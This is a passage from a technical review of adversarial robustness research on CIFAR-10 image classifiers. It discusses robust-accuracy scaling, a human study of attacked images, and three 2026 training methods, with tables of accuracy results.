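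An extrapolation over nearly nine powers of ten could easily be wrong. It also assumes that the type of network and training method stay the same, while Bartoldson and colleagues call for more efficient algorithms and better architectures. The law does not predict standard accuracy separately, because the TRADES loss combines errors on clean images with changes in the network's output under attack, and a limit on robust accuracy does not determine how much standard accuracy a robust network must lose.

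### Attacked images that people also misread

To understand the limit, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people adversarial images that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimate that human accuracy on AutoAttack images would also be about 90%. The remaining tenth no longer fit their original labels. One picture of a horse, for example, had changed enough that people disagreed with its label.

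The best network misclassifies about 26% of attacked images. If people classified all the others correctly, an overall human error of 10% would mean they misread nearly four in ten of the images that fool the network. The exact share is uncertain because the study was small. The result also depends on which network the attacker targets. Earlier work that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones.

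Two arguments that accuracy and robustness are compatible depend on small perturbations leaving the correct label unchanged. Raghunathan and colleagues assumed this, and the perfect classifier of Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues requires it. The study's results weaken this assumption, which seems to fail for a noticeable share of CIFAR-10 images at radius 8/255.

This does not prove that robustness must reduce standard accuracy. A classifier that keeps the label "horse" on the changed image loses standard accuracy only if clean images of another class look much like that image. Distances between images suggest that such pairs are rare among the samples. But adversarial training at this radius may teach networks to label some images "horse" when they no longer look like horses, which could blur the boundary between the classes.

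### Three methods from 2026

Wang, Ye and colleagues define boundary samples as training images that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack of radius 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual radius. Weakening the training attack to that radius on these samples raised the network's standard accuracy and had almost no effect on its robustness. Weakening it on the other images made the network much less robust.

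They suggest that full-strength attacks on boundary samples complicate the decision boundary without teaching the network anything that carries over to new images. Their method keeps the weaker attack on these samples and adds a second term to the loss. It takes two altered versions of an image, $x_a$ and $x_b$, such as different crops, and attacks each to get $x_a'$ and $x_b'$. The prediction on a blend of the attacked versions should then match the same blend of the clean predictions:

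$$\ell\Big(f\big(\lambda x_a'+(1-\lambda)x_b'\big),\ \lambda f(x_a)+(1-\lambda)f(x_b)\Big)$$

With λ between 0 and 1, this encourages predictions to change gradually across a region instead of only agreeing at single points. The supporting theorem shows that, in a Gaussian model, enough fresh unlabelled examples can close a gap between standard and robust error. Methods of this kind usually use altered copies of the labelled images, which are not independent new examples, so the theorem applies only loosely to the actual experiments.

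Lee and colleagues also treat some training images differently, but choose them by difficulty. An image counts as hard if the network keeps misclassifying its clean version during training. They trained networks on just the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 images:

| Training images | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
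| 10,000 easiest | 78.5% | 61.6% | 39.6% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.6% | 19.9% | 8.7% |

Ordinary training worked about equally well with both sets. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 17 points on the easy images and by 58 on the hard ones. The last result in the table is worse than random guessing. Lee and colleagues conclude that hard images have few features that survive an attack, so an adversarially trained network can fit them only by memorising them.

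In a second test, they trained a network on all but the 5,000 hardest training images. Under attack, it classified almost none of those images correctly, whereas a network trained on them classified up to 100% of them correctly. The hard images were in effect test images for the first network. If every copy of a network fails on such images in the same way, most of the error is adversarial bias. Memorising whichever hard images happen to be in the training set could add variance elsewhere.

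The timing of the memorisation also helps explain robust overfitting. After the learning rate first dropped, the network began to fit the attacked versions of the hard images, and its robust test accuracy fell at the same time. Its accuracy on the easy training images hardly changed.

Removing the 10,000 hardest images made the network more robust but less accurate on clean images. Lee and colleagues therefore keep them and soften their labels. The easiest image keeps a target probability of 1 for its class, while harder images get lower targets, with the rest of the probability spread over the other classes. The softening starts ten epochs before the first drop in the learning rate.

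The table compares both methods with standard adversarial training. The first two rows use AutoAttack and the others A³.

| Change | Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker attacks and blending | ResNet-18 | 82.9 → 83.7% | 46.7 → 47.9% |
| Weaker attacks and blending | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5 → 87.5% | 51.0 → 51.8% |
| Removing the 10,000 hardest images | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.2 → 84.7% | 51.8 → 53.4% |
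| Softer labels for hard images | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.2 → 87.1% | 51.8 → 54.0% |

Neither method recovers much standard accuracy. The gain is under a point on ResNet-18 and within the normal variation between runs on the larger network. Softer labels mainly improve robustness, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. Softening all labels by the same average amount raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points, so it matters that the method selects the hard images.

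A third method starts from networks pretrained on a large photograph collection. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) first uses a short period of adversarial training to identify the parameters that training on attacks would change most. The method then updates only the top 5% and freezes the rest. In one vision transformer, the top 5% accounted for 68% of the total size of the gradients.

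On CIFAR-10, this beat LoRA, a common method that trains only small added matrices, by three points of accuracy on clean images and almost three points under 20-step PGD. Its robust accuracy also exceeded that of full adversarial training on that network. Setting the chosen parameters to zero lowered accuracy under attack from 43.6% to 3.7%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8%, so they are not specific to robustness.

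The main experiments in all three papers report accuracy, not bias or variance. Simpler boundaries and less memorisation should mostly reduce variance. If they do, the small gains in standard accuracy would fit Yu and colleagues' finding that bias is the larger term. The sparse method preserves what the network learned earlier, so it might instead lower bias, as adversarial pre-training did. Split-and-retrain could test both guesses.

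### How much of the accuracy loss remains

The 2024 record network is only 1.1 points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on the leaderboard, but this understates the remaining loss because the robust network is much larger and was trained with 300 million extra images. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the best ordinary networks are close to 100% accurate on CIFAR-10, which would put the loss at about six points, though those networks may also have had other advantages. A fair estimate requires an ordinary network with the same architecture and the same images. Raghunathan and colleagues made such a comparison for self-training, and 4.6 points of the loss remained.

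Standard and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 have risen together, so the early networks were far from the best possible combination of the two. These gains improved the trade-off that trained networks achieve, but they did not move the population-level frontier, which depends on the images, their labels and the allowed attacks, not on the amount of training data. We therefore can't tell from the gains whether standard and robust accuracy would still conflict with unlimited data.
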